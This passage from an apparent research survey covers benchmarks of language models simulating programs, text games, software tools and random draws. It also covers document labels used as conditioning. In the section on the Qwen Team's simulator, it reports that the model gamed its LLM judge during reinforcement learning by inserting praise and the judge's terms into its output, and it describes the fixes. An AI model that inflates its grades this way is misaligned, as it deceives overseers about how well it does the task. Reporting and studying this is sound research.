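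Another way to limit how much familiar code helps the model is to state a programming language's rules in the prompt and check whether the model follows them. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) deals with this kind of test. Researchers can also look for a program's variables in the network's internal activity.

Reasoning about a program's code is sometimes better than executing it step by step, and it is the only way to show that a program will run forever, because no finite trace can show that a loop never ends. Meta's team tested whether its Code World Model could do this with 230 Python programs, half of which never stop on some input. The model had to say that a program always stops or give an input on which it doesn't. *CWM* reports that the model was right about 94% of the time with reasoning and 37% without. Its correct answers about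 endless programs must have involved some general reasoning about the code, or a lucky guess.

Even a good shortcut leaves some calculation to do. In a small trial, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a useful fact about each of 12 hard programs, such as a rule for how a value changes from one round of a loop to the next. The model got 26 of 36 answers right with these facts and 24 without them. When the researchers also asked for a written explanation, it got 24 right with or without the facts. In some of the wrong answers, the model stated the rule correctly but then made an arithmetic mistake or misread the input.

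## Experiments on simulated game worlds and software tools

The programs in those tests run once and stop. A game world or a booking system keeps its state from one action to the next, so a simulator has to predict what each action changes as well as what the player or user sees. Researchers need the complete state before and after every action to check both predictions. A game or tool written as an ordinary program can record that state by saving all its variables at each step.

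### GPT-4 as a text-game engine

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested how well GPT-4 could simulate 31 text games about everyday science, such as mixing paint or getting a bath to the right temperature. They recorded 76,369 transitions between game states. A typical state listed about ten objects with properties such as temperature and location. GPT-4 received the true current state, the player's action and usually the game's rules, and had to predict the next state. The test used 2,954 of the transitions, chosen to cover every kind of action and to include steps that change nothing.

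| What GPT-4 had to predict | Best accuracy on steps that change something |
|---|---|
| direct effects of the player's action | 77.1% |
| effects that the environment causes by itself | 49.7% |
| both at once | 59.9% |

The last figure can be higher than the one above it because many actions, such as picking up an apple, have no further effect on the environment. When there was a further effect, GPT-4 often made only the direct change, even in cases that it got right when asked about the environment separately. It handled simple on/off properties well. Most of its errors involved arithmetic or background knowledge, such as working out a new water temperature or the right aperture for a camera. When GPT-4 wasn't given the rules of the game, its best score on direct and further effects together fell to 54.1%.

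Four of the researchers also did the task themselves and got 80% right, against 49% for GPT-4. The comparison is biased against GPT-4 because the researchers used the five games on which it did worst and chose steps so that it would fail about half of them.

### Ten steps in a row

Wang and colleagues always gave GPT-4 the true state, so they tested single steps only. To estimate what would happen in a rollout, they multiplied the best accuracy by itself ten times:

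$$0.599^{10} \approx 0.006$$

On this estimate, a ten-step simulation would be right less than 1% of the time. The calculation assumes that every step changes the state, which is rarely true of a real game. This assumption makes little difference for GPT-4, which got only 63.5% of the steps that change nothing right in the same condition. If five of the ten steps changed nothing, the estimate would rise from 0.6% to 0.8%. But if a model made no mistakes on those steps and matched GPT-4 on the rest, the estimate for ten steps with two changes would be $0.599^2$, or 36%.

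The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. If they aren't, the estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose a model simulates half of all games perfectly and gets 20% of steps right in the rest. Its average accuracy is 60%, so the formula gives less than 1% for ten steps, but half of its ten-step simulations contain no mistakes. Suppose instead that one step in every ten needs a temperature calculation that the model always gets wrong, and that it gets the other steps right. Its average accuracy is 90%, so the formula gives 35% for ten steps, but every ten-step simulation contains a mistake. GPT-4's errors did cluster in certain properties, so the true figure could be higher or lower than the estimate.

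The formula gives the chance of ten correct steps, which differs from the chance that the final state is right. If a simulator wrongly leaves a lamp on and the player then switches it off, the mistake disappears. But a model that works from its own faulty state may do worse than one that is given the correct state at every step. I would treat the figure as a good reason to test long simulations directly, not as a measurement of one. The same formula gives the human researchers about 11% on their harder sample.

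### Rewarding a completely correct state

Ordinary training scores each token separately, so a state with one wrong temperature among hundreds of correct tokens scores almost as well as a perfect one. In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) first trained a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on answers to the text-game task from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then switched to reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. An answer scored 1 if the whole predicted state was right and 0 otherwise. In another version, they tailored the scoring to the structure of the games.

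| Model | Steps that change nothing | Steps that change something | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| small model, before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
| after copying DeepSeek-R1's answers | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| after reinforcement learning, scores of 1 or 0 | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| after reinforcement learning, tailored scores | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4 | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

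Wu and colleagues say that their small model rivals GPT-4 overall, and the last column supports this. But most of the gain from reinforcement learning came on steps where the right answer is to leave the state unchanged. Judging from these percentages, about 59% of the test steps were of that kind. A program that always copied the old state would therefore score about 59%, more than the model trained with scores of 1 or 0. On steps that change the state, the best version of the small model got 33.8%, well below the 51.6% in GPT-4's row and the 59.9% GPT-4 got when it wrote out the complete state.

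The same method also improved predictions of how a web page changes after a click, raising the F1 score from 49.9% to 65.1%. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that are real with the share of real changes that the model predicts.

### Seven models with the code in front of them

GPT-4 is now an old model, and it had only a description of each game's rules. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, May 2026) gave seven newer models the program code of the tool they had to simulate. The tools were small pieces of software from 167 environments, such as a fund manager's database or a phone login system. Each of the 400 samples contained the full state, one call to the tool and the code that handles the call, so the model did not have to remember any history or guess the rules.

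The model had to produce the tool's reply and a list of every change to the stored data. Liu and colleagues applied the list to the old state, and both the reply and the resulting state had to match the real program's exactly. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the seven models with reasoning mode off.

| Real changes to the stored data | Samples | State right | Reply right |
|---|---|---|---|
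| none | 100 | 99–100% | 66–84% |
| 1 or 2 | 50 | 22–50% | 10–96% |
| 3 to 6 | 200 | 8.5–17.5% | 12.5–81.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28% | 8–74% |

On samples in which something changed, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 10% of the states right and the other six models got between 17% and 23%. When samples in which nothing changed are included, Qwen3.5-397B had the best score, 42.3%, while a simulator that never changed anything would get 25%.

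Some mistakes look like forgetting, even though the prompt contained the relevant state. In one case, a call tried to mark an "in progress" task as completed. Three models rejected the call for false reasons: DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that the task was already completed, Gemini 3.1 Pro cited an unmet dependency, and MiniMax-M2.7 said it could not find the task.

Another call added three wildlife sightings to a database. Three models rejected all of them for having invalid latitudes, even though a latitude such as 38.75 is valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates made within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. Real databases often have such checks, and the models apparently imitated them instead of following the code they had been given. The older models that La Malfa and colleagues tested made a similar mistake when they gave the usual answer for an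 altered version of a familiar function.

Liu and colleagues also trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, on 6,230 examples from other environments. It got 45.3% of the states right overall, slightly more than any of the seven large models. A version trained only on calls that change something got 47.5%, but it never gave the right reply to calls that changed nothing. The first model got only 2% of states right when there were five changes, so the problem does not seem close to solved.

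### A right reply over a wrong state

A user of a simulated tool sees only its reply. In one sample, someone enters a one-time code to log in, and the real program makes five changes to its data, including recording the attempt, marking the code as used, setting a flag for a successful verification and saving the time. Six of the seven models gave exactly the right reply, but no model produced the right state. DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5 left out the flag and the time.

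The user would notice nothing at this point. But if a later action depended on the flag, the simulated system would treat someone who had just logged in as unverified, and the error would appear to come from the later action. A single-step test can't show this later failure, because each sample starts from the true state.

Replies were often exactly right even when the state was wrong. With three changes, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly the right reply in 72% to 86% of the cases where the state was wrong. With six changes, the range was 23% to 72%. The paper's text puts the figure at 60% or more for these four models at every number of changes, but its own table shows lower figures.

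Claude Sonnet 4.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 seem to be exceptions, since their replies rarely matched the real tool's when something changed. This was mainly because they left out the structure around the message. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would return `Security not found` where the real tool returned the same words inside a record with a success field. Liu and colleagues suggest that such models might be safer to use because their errors are more visible. I doubt this, because a mismatched reply is weak evidence that the state is wrong. In the group of failed calls, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every state right, yet only 15% of its replies matched. Anyone who uses a simulator in place of a real tool also has no real reply to compare with.

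### Values that nobody could predict

The login program saves the time from the computer's clock. Like the output of `date`, this time is external content that no model can work out. Qwen3.5-397B was the only model to list all five changes, but its estimate of the time was 34 seconds off, so exact matching counted its whole state as wrong.

Liu and colleagues estimated how much of the low accuracy comes from such values by examining samples with three or more changes in which the model's state was wrong. Depending on the model, 23% to 28% of these samples involved a time or another value created while the program ran. GPT-5.4 got 48 of the 250 samples with three or more changes right, or 19%, and about 57 of its 202 failures involved an unpredictable value. Counting those 57 as correct, which assumes they contained no other mistakes, would raise its score to 42%, a rough upper limit. The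 same calculation raises DeepSeek-V3.2's score from 8% to 30%.

The true correction must be smaller than that, because many of these states contained other errors. In the login example, every model except Qwen3.5-397B also got at least one other value wrong. So exact matching may make the models look considerably worse than they are, but it can't explain most of their failures.

Liu and colleagues give no such count for samples with one or two changes, where the problem may also be serious. For example, the call that completes a task makes two changes. It sets the status and records the time, so a model could match the resulting state exactly only by luck.

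### When more changes are easier

Liu and colleagues call the drop in accuracy a "state-change cliff". To check it, they made a larger set with 100 samples for each number of changes from 0 to 12.

| Number of changes | State right, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% |
| 1 | 53–81% |
| 2 | 22–39% |
| 3 | 0–30% |
| 5 | 1–6% |
| 7 | 6–24% |
| 12 | 0–10% |

Accuracy falls most steeply between one change and two. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 81% on updates with one change but 39% on updates with two. If each change were an independent chance to make a mistake, it would have scored about 66% on two. Something else must make updates with two changes harder. Unpredictable timestamps could be part of the reason, since software often records the time whenever it changes a status.

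Accuracy then rises again at seven changes. In the original 400 samples, nearly all the successes at seven or more changes came from repetitive updates. For example, one call made ten changes by blocking ten consecutive days in a property's calendar, and all the models included in that check got it right. They only had to repeat one entry with the date moved forward. The login program makes half as many changes, but each follows a different rule. The number of changes is therefore a poor measure of a transition's difficulty, much as the number of steps was for programs.

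Reasoning mode had little effect. With reasoning on, the seven models got 19% to 25% of the changed states right, compared with 10% to 23% without it. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10% to 19%, while GPT-5.4 stayed at 22.7%. Reasoning helped much more in Chen and colleagues' tests on ordinary programs, where it added between 33 and 55 percentage points.

Part of the difference may be that a model can't work out the time on a clock by reasoning. Reasoning did improve some models' replies. With reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of exact replies to calls that changed something rose from 12% to 61%, but its accuracy on states rose by only about two points. A user who judged the simulation by its replies would therefore have overestimated how much it had improved.

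### Judging the output instead of matching it

In June 2026, the Qwen Team published AgentWorldBench, which uses a language model as the judge because exact matching can't work for a search engine or a web page, where much of the content could reasonably differ. The benchmark, described in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, has 2,170 samples from the seven kinds of environment that the team's own models simulate. The team collected the samples by recording AI agents as they worked on existing benchmark tasks in real environments. The simulator receives the real history up to some point and the agent's next action, and has to predict what the environment shows next. Unlike in *EnvSimBench*, it isn't given the hidden state.

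The judge, GPT-5.2, compares the prediction with the real result and grades it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. Its instructions divide content into three classes:

| Class of content | Example | What counts as right |
|---|---|---|
| fixed by the commands and the history | text that `echo` prints | an exact match |
| already in the environment | the installed version of a compiler | a plausible value in the right format |
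| created while running | a process number or a time | a value in the right format and range |

The first class corresponds to recorded and computable content. The other two allow a simulator to invent details it cannot know, such as a process number of 42731 when the real one was 18204. Qwen3.5-397B's guess at the login time would probably have passed.

The judge's grades, averaged and converted to a scale from 0 to 100, gave the following best results among the models tested:

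| Environment | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| desktop operating systems | 70.20 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| tool calls | 70.10 | GPT-5.4 |
| software engineering | 68.49 | the Qwen Team's trained simulator |
| Android phones | 61.74 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| terminals | 59.18 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| web pages | 54.66 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| web search | 37.82 | the Qwen Team's trained simulator |

Search, where nearly everything is external content, was the hardest environment for every model. Factuality was also the weakest of the five dimensions according to all three judges, while format and consistency were the strongest.

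The team's larger simulator had the best average, 58.71, followed by GPT-5.4 with 58.25 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 57.80. A lead of less than half a point is weak evidence, and the team also built the benchmark. It kept the benchmark's sources separate from its training data, but it trained the simulator with a reward based on the same five dimensions, so the simulator, unlike its competitors, was trained for this kind of grading.

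The choice of judge seems to matter less. Gemini 3 Flash gave the highest grades, GPT-5.2 the lowest, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell in between, but all three ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 means identical orders). The judges could still share a weakness, because they all followed the same instructions.

The team also wrote programs that automatically check specific behaviours, such as whether the simulator reports an error when a file is missing or remembers an earlier change. A language model then checked for outputs that might fool these programs. GPT-5.4 came first on this test with 72.9%, followed by two Claude models and then the team's simulator with 67.1%. This order comes from the paper's table, although its text says that the simulator came second. Compared with the team's starting model, the trained simulator gained 7.1 points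 on the automatic checks and 4.0 on the judged benchmark. These gains are better evidence that the training worked than its rank among other models.

### How the Qwen Team trained its simulator

In the first of three training stages, the model learned to continue more than 10 million recorded interactions. It also trained on specialist texts in subjects such as law, medicine and computer security, because simulating a hospital system, for example, requires some medical knowledge. Many tool replies only repeat the request, so the team excluded about 95% of such text from the loss. It also removed steps from the phone, web and desktop recordings where the screen didn't change, because they could teach the model to copy the previous state whatever the user did. Such a model would do well on the half of the text-game test where the state doesn't change and fail on the rest.

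In the second stage, the model learned to reason before predicting. Another model wrote three attempts at each example, a judge picked the best, and the team kept 7,094 that were good enough. The last stage was reinforcement learning, with 90% of the reward based on a judge's grades on the five dimensions and 10% on programs that checked the output. For this stage, the team used only one randomly chosen step from each recorded session, because training collapsed when they used several steps that shared most of their history.

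During reinforcement learning, the simulator learned to raise its grades without simulating any better. It inserted praise into the simulated output, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and repeated key terms from the judge's instructions. A real tool would not print such things, but the judge gave higher grades to outputs that contained them.

The team made three changes to stop this. They based part of the reward on programs that check the output, which praise does not affect. They had the judge require an exact match for content with only one right answer. They also showed the judge only the marked prediction, without the model's reasoning. Other kinds of reward had worked badly. One depended on whether the judge thought the output could plausibly have come from a real environment. This in effect rewarded only surface fidelity, and training with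 it made almost no progress.

In a separate experiment, the team applied reinforcement learning to a smaller model using terminal sessions only, then tested it on other environments too:

| Environment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| terminals | 32.8 | 47.0 |
| software engineering | 52.0 | 63.5 |
| web search | 20.2 | 32.0 |
| tool calls | 53.5 | 58.5 |

The team takes this as a sign that the model learned general things about how environments respond to actions. That may be part of the explanation, especially for software engineering, which also involves running commands. But the model's search score rose by almost twelve points, even though terminal sessions teach a model very little about what is on the web. Scores outside terminals also began to improve within the first ten training steps. The model could have quickly learned what a good prediction looks like, or what the judge rewards,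 and applied that everywhere. Running the automatic checks on the same model before and after training would help distinguish these explanations.

The trained simulator's written reasoning is sometimes impressive. In one session, it had to predict the result of requesting a page from a local web server and passing the response to a program that formats data. The server needed Node.js, which was missing. The model worked out that the server had never started, so the request would fail silently, and the formatting program would receive nothing and print a particular error.

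In another session, the simulator counted a file's characters one by one, including the invisible line breaks, and correctly gave the file's size as 53 bytes. ChatGPT had miscounted a much shorter file in 2022. The team chose these examples, so they show what the simulator can do but not how often it succeeds.

### Why the scores are not comparable

GPT-5.4 scores 42.0 in *EnvSimBench* and 58.25 in AgentWorldBench, but the two scores can't be compared directly. The first is the percentage of states it predicted completely correctly, while the second is an average of grades that give partial credit for partly wrong predictions.

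AgentWorldBench also differs from *EnvSimBench* in grading only what the environment shows. A simulator that replied correctly to the login but left out the verification flag could get full marks for that step in AgentWorldBench, but would get no credit for the state in *EnvSimBench*. Similarly, guessing the time wrong by 34 seconds makes an otherwise perfect state wrong in *EnvSimBench*, but AgentWorldBench's judge could still give the answer full marks.

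Finally, the models are given different information. If the prompt contains the complete state and the code, a wrong prediction means that the model misapplied the code or could not have known the value. If the prompt contains only the history, the model may instead have lost track of the state or never learned how the tool works. A fair comparison would require scoring the same outputs in both ways.

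### Keeping the state outside the model

One remedy for a simulator that loses track of the state is to store the state elsewhere. Long and colleagues built Trace2Env in October 2026 to do this when the original software is unavailable but records of its use survive. Without further training, a language model first compiles the records into a "worldbook" of the possible actions, the kinds of state to track and the rules that seem to govern them. The worldbook also contains examples and lists the records that support each rule.

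During a simulation, the system keeps the worldbook, the current state and the session history separate. If the user types `cat report.txt`, the worldbook shows how a terminal displays a file, the state records what this file now contains, and the history shows how it got those contents. An old record from someone else's session may involve a file with the same name but different contents, so the system labels each piece of evidence as supporting, uncertain or useful only for its format. This prevents the model from copying facts from that other session.

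The model then proposes a reply and a list of changes to the state. Ordinary code tries the changes on a copy and checks them against the worldbook's rules. If they pass, the code saves them for the next step. A deleted file therefore stays deleted in the record even if the deletion happened hundreds of steps ago and printed nothing.

Long and colleagues tested single predictions in seven environments, four of them from AgentWorldBench, and longer interactions in two text games. They report higher grades than with ordinary prompting on all five AgentWorldBench dimensions. In the text games, the actions an agent took in the simulation were also more often valid when the researchers replayed them in the real game.

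The results from *EnvSimBench* suggest a limit to this remedy. The seven models were given the complete, correct state and still got fewer than 25% of the changed states right overall, even in reasoning mode. An external record keeps a change from being lost later, but only if the model outputs the change in the first place. If the model omits the verification flag after a login, the record will lack it too. Long and colleagues' checks can reject a proposed change that breaks a rule, but they may miss a change that the model never proposed.

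Training on the environment itself addresses that part of the problem more directly. Li and colleagues found in *From Word to World* that such training makes simulations substantially more faithful, according to the summary in *Qwen-AgentWorld*. The gain depends on how complex the environment is and how much of its behaviour the training data covers. For instance, a simulator trained on records of successful logins may predict poorly what happens after a failed one.

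Li and colleagues' test of long rollouts, like Long and colleagues' later one, replays in the real game the actions an agent took in the simulated one. This avoids the assumptions behind the estimate of $0.599^{10}$, because the simulator builds on its own earlier output. The test is also less strict than one that requires the whole state to match. If the simulator puts the wrong objects in a drawer that the agent never opens, the replay still succeeds. But if the agent walks through a door that is open in the simulation and locked in the real game, it will get stuck in the replay, even if the simulator got every other detail right.

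## Experiments on document formats, random draws and physical systems

Unlike a game or a booking system, many processes recorded in text take no commands, such as a web page that fills up with product reviews, a series of coin tosses or the readings from a thermometer. These processes resemble a speaker less than a terminal session does, so they are a good test of how wide a range of processes one model can simulate.

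### Labels for kinds of document

A base model usually has to infer from the text itself what kind of document it is continuing. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, supplied that information directly. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and put a label, such as `Wikipedia` or `Reviews`, in front of each training sequence. The model learned

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, c)$$

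where $c$ is the label and $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the tokens of the text. Anyone using the model can then keep the opening words the same and change only the label:

| Label | Opening words | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| `Horror` | A knife | a scene with a scream and a spider |
| `Reviews` | A knife | praise for a sharp knife, and a line reading "Rating: 4.0" |
| `Relationships` | My neighbor is | a complaint about people who have started behaving badly |
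| `Legal` | My neighbor is | a dispute over a swimming pool and a lease |
| `Wikipedia` | Anarchism is | an encyclopedia article in long paragraphs |
| `Books` | Anarchism is | a political argument with a line break every dozen words or so |

The label changed the subject, style and layout. The line breaks under `Books` resemble those in the plain-text files of Project Gutenberg, a library of digitised books that was part of the training data.

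In one part of the data, each page was labelled with its web address. Keskar and colleagues invented a CNN address for a story about a US president meeting a British prime minister, then changed only the year. The model wrote about Bush and Blair for 2007, Obama and Cameron for 2014, and Trump and May for 2018. The layout also changed. The 2007 story opens with "LONDON, England (CNN)", while the later ones open with "JUST WATCHED", a caption from the video player on CNN's pages.

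These pages reproduce CNN's format more accurately than the news. The address is dated September 2007, but Blair had left office that June. The 2018 story reports the first meeting between Trump and May, who had in fact met in January 2017. Two other invented addresses, for different websites, carry the date 20 September 2018, and their stories both give that date and the time 10:51 a.m. One correctly adds that it was a Thursday. Keskar and colleagues recommend a sampling method that nearly always picks the most likely token, which may be why two unrelated stories have the same time.

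### A kind of document or a kind of author

Andreas's small network inferred what kind of author had written a document, whereas a label such as `Reviews` covers thousands of authors with different opinions who write in the same format. When Keskar and colleagues added a rating of 5.0 to that label, their model wrote praise, and when they added 1.0, it wrote complaints. The format stayed the same while the opinion changed, so the model had learned the format separately from any one reviewer's views.

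The video caption is stronger evidence, because the website's software adds "JUST WATCHED" to the top of a story and no reporter writes it. A model has to predict such text even though it expresses nobody's intention, as in janus's argument about timestamps.

One of the experiments combined two document formats. The translation data consisted of single sentences in shuffled order, so consecutive lines under the `Translation` label were unrelated. Keskar and colleagues then put the label of a diet forum in front of a line in the translation format. The model kept the translation data's alternation between English and German but took continuity from the forum data, so the lines now formed a connected story about losing ten kilograms.

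These are selected examples, and there is no count of how often a label failed. The labels also give some information about authors, because different people write on different sites. To properly separate the site's influence from the author's, researchers would need text by the same people on several sites, labeled by person and site.

Keskar and colleagues also ran the model in reverse, to find the label under which a given text was most likely:

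$$p(c \mid x) \propto p(x \mid c)\,p(c)$$

Every label had the same prior probability $p(c)$. The opening of a Shakespeare sonnet was, sensibly, most likely under Project Gutenberg. But adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed which forums ranked highest for it. The model had evidently learned how punctuation differs between sources.

### Web addresses in newer models

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to newer models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the website's address before each document, for example `URL: en.wikipedia.org`. They scored the model only on the document, so it learned to predict what follows an address but not the address itself. They left the addresses out for the last 10%, because a model that always sees them in training does badly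 without them.

They then put different addresses before the same quiz questions. The scores below are the percentages of right answers on four standard sets of questions, by a model with 1.6 billion parameters:

| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.7 | 48.4 | 69.6 | 43.2 |
| boards.4chan.org, a forum known for offensive posts | 53.6 | 47.8 | 66.7 | 41.1 |
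| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9 | 52.4 | 70.7 | 45.7 |

Gao and colleagues used about 1,000 questions per set, so a one-point gap could easily be chance, but the 7.3-point gap between the two sites on CommonsenseQA is too large for that. The model and questions were the same for both sites, so some of the wrong answers came from simulating the page rather than from a lack of knowledge. The trivia address may have helped because such sites are accurate or because they contain many questions followed by answers, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

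Web addresses can also affect models trained without them. Starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address made an ordinary base model's text less toxic, though the effect was larger in the model trained with addresses. The effect on standard tests was small. Invented addresses that suited each task, such as `factquizmaster.com`, raised the average score over ten tasks by 0.5 points in the model trained with addresses and by 0.1 in the ordinary one.

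In another version, Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string, such as `7dsjuj3a-olp0`. The model scored 56.7% on average, the same as with real addresses, while a model trained without either scored 55.7%. They conclude that the label helps mainly by telling the model which documents belong together. This fits the idea that the model learns kinds of document, since a random string doesn't describe an author or a topic. But it can't explain why an invented address such as `factquizmaster.com` works, because the model can only respond to that address by using the words in it.

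Gao and colleagues ran each experiment once, and real web text differs between sites in too many ways to list. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) therefore questions whether labels always help. It compares training with and without them on artificial languages. The researchers write the grammars, so they know exactly how the sources differ.

### What a biased coin costs

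A simulation of a random process also needs distributional fidelity, and the log loss from training gives a way to measure it.

Suppose a real coin is fair, but a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.3. With logarithms to base 2, which express the loss in bits, the average loss per flip is

$$-\tfrac12\log_2 0.7 \;-\; \tfrac12\log_2 0.3 \;\approx\; 0.257 + 0.868 \;\approx\; 1.126$$

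A model that gives both sides 0.5 has a loss of exactly 1 bit per flip, about 0.126 bits lower than the biased model's. Over a record of 100 real flips with 50 heads, the difference adds up to about 12.6 bits, so the fair model assigns the record a probability about 6,000 times higher ($2^{12.6}$) than the biased model does.

Larger biases add much more loss. Marks and colleagues give an example in which a coin toss decides between a pleasant and a harmful task, and the chat model assigned 88% probability to heads and 1% to tails. If the coin was supposed to be fair, the extra loss is about 2.4 bits.

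### Chat training makes draws less random

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, tested how further training affects random draws. They compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four versions that had different kinds of further training. They asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each, at two model sizes.

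The base models' answers were not perfectly uniform, and 7 was the most common. But the answers from the four other versions were at least roughly ten times further from uniform on West and Potts's statistic. Meta's own chat version answered 7 most of the time. People asked for a random number also tend to pick 7, so the habit probably comes from human text, and chat training exaggerates it. The models with 70 billion parameters were less uniform than those with 8 billion, even among the base models.

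Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, found the same effect in other models by reading the probabilities directly. They asked for a random digit, switched off reasoning mode and recorded the probability of each possible first token. These are the percentages for OLMo 3 7B, an openly released model, before and after the training that makes it reason and answer questions:

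| Digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 5.9 | 8.0 | 13.2 | 13.6 | 12.4 | 10.0 | 11.7 | 9.4 | 5.7 |
| After further training | 0.6 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 69.4 | 4.4 | 8.3 | 0.07 | 15.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Measured against a uniform draw, the base model's extra loss is about 0.06 bits per digit, and the trained model's is about 3.1 bits.

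Much of this is probably due to how the two kinds of training score an answer. Log loss rewards a base model for matching frequencies. In later training, a grader usually judges one answer at a time and scores a reply of 7 as highly as a reply of 2. If training makes 7 more likely, no single reply looks wrong, so the scores don't correct the shift. West and Potts similarly point out that such models tend to converge on one correct-looking response.

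Unpredictability also matters in games. West and Potts had the models play rock-paper-scissors against a program that could see the probability they gave each move and always countered the most likely one. A player who chose uniformly at random would break even. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more rounds per hundred than it won, and Meta's chat version lost 50 more. The base model's most likely move typically had a probability of around a half, compared with a third in perfect play.

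Newer and larger models have the same problem. Gu and colleagues asked Google's Gemini models 1,024 separate times to guard one of four servers, and told them to choose each with equal probability. An attacker who learned the pattern could pick the least guarded server and succeed 99.9% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro or Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 75% against a guard who chose uniformly at random.

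The order of the options can affect a model's choice more than the options themselves. Models mostly chose "up" from the list "left, right, up, down, fire". When Gu and colleagues moved "up" and "down" to the front, the models mostly chose "left" and "right", which were now third and fourth. They also varied the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours likely tokens. Higher temperatures brought the frequencies somewhat closer to the target but never close enough to pass a statistical test, and very high ones produced malformed answers.

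### One draw in each session, or many in a row

The Linux command `shuf -i 1-6 -n 1` prints a random number from 1 to 6. A user could run it 1,000 times in one simulated terminal, or open 1,000 simulated terminals and run it once in each. Both methods should give the same frequencies on a real machine, but they don't in a language model, because later numbers in a session depend on the earlier ones in the transcript.

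*Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) compared two ways of drawing random numbers from 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each model produced 1,000 numbers in a single reply and also answered 1,000 separate requests for one number. The requests covered 15 distributions, such as a coin that gives 1 with probability 0.7 or a bell curve with a given mean. A set passed if a statistical test could not distinguish it from the right distribution. An ideal sampler would pass about 99% of the time.

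| | 1,000 numbers in one reply | 1,000 separate requests |
|---|---|---|
| Distributions passed by the best model | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |
| Distributions passed by the median model | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Error in the share of 1s from the 0.7 coin | at most 0.16 | up to 0.32 |

In the separate requests, seven of the eleven models had errors between 0.29 and 0.32 on the coin. A model that answered 1 every time would be off by about 0.3, so these seven probably gave the more likely outcome nearly every time. That would be the best strategy for guessing a single toss, but a simulation has to produce a 0 in three tosses out of ten.

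Within a single reply, a model can compensate for too many 1s by writing more 0s. This brings the frequencies closer to the target but makes the draws depend on each other, whereas real tosses are independent. West and Potts measured this dependence by asking models for a sequence of ten random numbers from 0 to 10. In a truly random list, about 3 of the 10 numbers repeat an earlier one, and only about one list in 650 has no repeats ($11!/11^{10} \approx 0.0015$). The base models' lists most often contained three repeats, as random lists do, while those from every chat-trained version most often contained none.

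At the larger size, three of the four trained versions matched the uniform frequencies better than the base model did. Checking only the frequencies would have ranked these three above the base model, even though the base model imitated the random process better. In Jan K's sequences of coin flips, the early model ada made the opposite mistake by tending to continue runs of identical results.

Gu and colleagues saw several such patterns in Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the prompt listed all the previous draws, the model avoided recent values. When the prompt listed only the last draw, it jumped back and forth between 7 and the low digits 1 and 2. When asked for 1,024 numbers at once, it sometimes repeated the same ten-digit sequence. Each digit then appears about equally often, but anyone who notices the cycle can predict the rest.

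Zhao and colleagues also tracked two models as the list of numbers in a single reply grew. Accuracy improved at first and then fell, declining steadily after about 1,000 numbers, which resembles state drift in a rollout. They also report a gradual decline across separate requests, which is harder to believe. Those requests share no text, so the thousandth should be no worse than the first. More requests can make a constant bias easier to detect without increasing it.

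The test that matters depends on how the model is used. A player who rolls dice throughout one text adventure needs good sequences of rolls. Someone who trains an AI agent on 1,000 copies of a simulated office, each starting with a random event, needs good single draws, and the results on separate requests suggest that most copies would start with the same event.

### Supplying the randomness from outside

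Models do much better at random draws when the prompt includes a random number. In one of Gu and colleagues' examples, the prompt contained 0.6394267984578837 and asked for a random choice from seven colours. The model multiplied the number by 7 to get about 4.48, rounded down, and chose colour 4, counting from 0. In the terms used for the terminal session, the random number changed the draw from free content to computable content.

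When given a random number for each draw, Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed the statistical test for uniform digits, and those with at least 8 billion also passed the test for a bell curve. So the larger models can produce these distributions but lack a source of randomness they can control. Random sampling of tokens doesn't solve this, because the model's token probabilities are already biased.

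Letting a model run real code also helps. But when Gu and colleagues tested Gemini, separate requests kept getting the same result, apparently because its code sandbox started the random-number generator from the same point every time. The draws became reliable only when the model added a line that set the starting point from the clock.

### Reading a rule from digit probabilities

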